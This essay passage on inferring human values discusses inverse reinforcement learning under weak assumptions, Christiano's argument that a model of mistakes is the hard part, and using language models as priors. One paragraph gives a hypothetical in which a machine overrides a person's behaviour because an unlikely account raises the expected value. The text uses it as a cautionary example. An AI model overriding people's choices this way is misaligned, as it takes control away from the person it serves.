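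Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to rely on a much weaker assumption. For each person, the observer assumes only a limit on how far that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, measured by the true reward, without specifying how people make mistakes. The observer then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Adding another person can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

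Suppose that Ann eats cake every evening, Ben eats salad every evening, and both have the same true reward function. The rewards for cake and salad can't be negative and must add up to 1. The observer assumes that Ann's choice earns at most 0.5 less than the best option, and Ben's at most 0.05 less. Salad may then be better than cake by up to 0.5, but cake can be better than salad by only 0.05, so salad is the safer choice for an assistant to serve. If the observer swaps the two limits, cake becomes the safer choice, even though Ann and Ben behave exactly as before.

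The theorems of Kim and colleagues require that the declared limits don't exclude any of the reward functions the observer hopes to find. If that condition holds, the error is at most the distance between the best behaviour and some mixture of the observed behaviours, plus the declared shortfall of that mixture. If salad is best, Ben's behaviour gives a bound of 0.05 (a distance of 0 plus a shortfall of 0.05). Another theorem shows that a varied enough group of people can reveal the right set of rewards even if none of them behaves nearly optimally.

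They also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on noisy rationality and the other on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error however small this bound becomes. So a loose but true assumption can be safer than a detailed but false one. Under the weaker assumption, though, a reward function that gives everything the same value always stays in the set, so the observer needs some further way to choose among the remaining reward functions.

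An account that the observer considers unlikely can also do harm. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann return to the machine that can override a person's behaviour. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 60, and that the machine could instead make them pursue something very easy to get. The machine gives a 10% chance to the account on which the person now truly wants this, which would make the override worth 100. On the more likely account, the person's wants haven't changed and the override is worth 58. The expected value of the override is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 58 = 62.2, so the machine overrides the person. A normative assumption may therefore have to give a bad account extremely little weight, not just less than the good one.

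### Is this just psychology?

In what Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary research will eventually fill in the missing assumptions, as many people would expect.

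Christiano argues that researchers normally measure progress on a model by its accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of mistakes to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard, and greater accuracy doesn't provide one. He therefore considers the model of mistakes the main part of the problem, and doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

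He accepts that simple models of error work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. Better cognitive science might produce an answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

A critic replied by imagining intelligent aliens whose values and biases are quite unlike ours. If the aliens cooperated and thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, the critic argued, we would surely come to understand what they wanted. On this view, finding out someone's values is like discovering a law of physics, and a suitable method could automate it. The critic adds that people who notice a bias in themselves usually say they acted stupidly, not that they have no idea what they want. This suggests there is a fact about which part of their behavior was the mistake.

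Christiano replied that he had already assumed the machine had unlimited powers of inference, and was asking what problem it should solve. He added that a person may consist of several processes with different preferences, or may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider things. Another participant in the discussion observed that we can check a forecast of human behaviour against what people do, but have no comparable way to detect an error in a procedure for extracting values.

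The critic is probably right that much of the work is empirical. Psychologists can study how strongly anchoring affects a particular person, how steeply they discount the future and what they would say about their own lapses, and the answers may contain most of the bits in an intended decomposition. But the alien example doesn't show that the whole problem is empirical. The researchers would bring their own ideas about what counts as wanting and erring, and might agree about the aliens because they shared those ideas. If everyone accepted a standard such as "a mistake is what the person would call a mistake after a night's sleep", psychologists could investigate the rest, but they couldn't discover by experiment that the standard was right.

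### Language models as a source of assumptions

Human writing contains many descriptions of temptation, confusion and regret, so an observer could use a language model trained on it to supply the missing prior over planners and reward functions. The observer would ask the model how plausible each combination of planner and reward function is as a description of a person. Most people would find it more natural that someone wants salad and gives in to cake than that someone wants cake and orders salad out of misplaced duty. If the model rates the first story as ten times more plausible, the observer starts with odds of 10 to 1 in its favor, without anyone having to write down a theory of temptation.

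Language models can learn a great deal about people's policies, that is, what they do. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues reported on Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. But Christiano's objection still applies, because a model can predict a choice accurately without classifying it as a mistake.

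Ryan Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the human theory of mind in a study first released in 2024. They found that several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But when the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, their inferences correlated strongly with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that other people are rational.

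Those models are now old, and newer ones may well predict irrational choices better. The result still matters because it distinguishes an accurate account of how people choose from the account people use to interpret each other, and a language model could supply either. If the intended decomposition is the one people would endorse, the second account may be the better guide, even where psychologists have shown it to be wrong. A designer would then have to decide whether to ask the language model how people actually behave or what an ordinary observer would conclude, since the two questions could lead to different reward functions.
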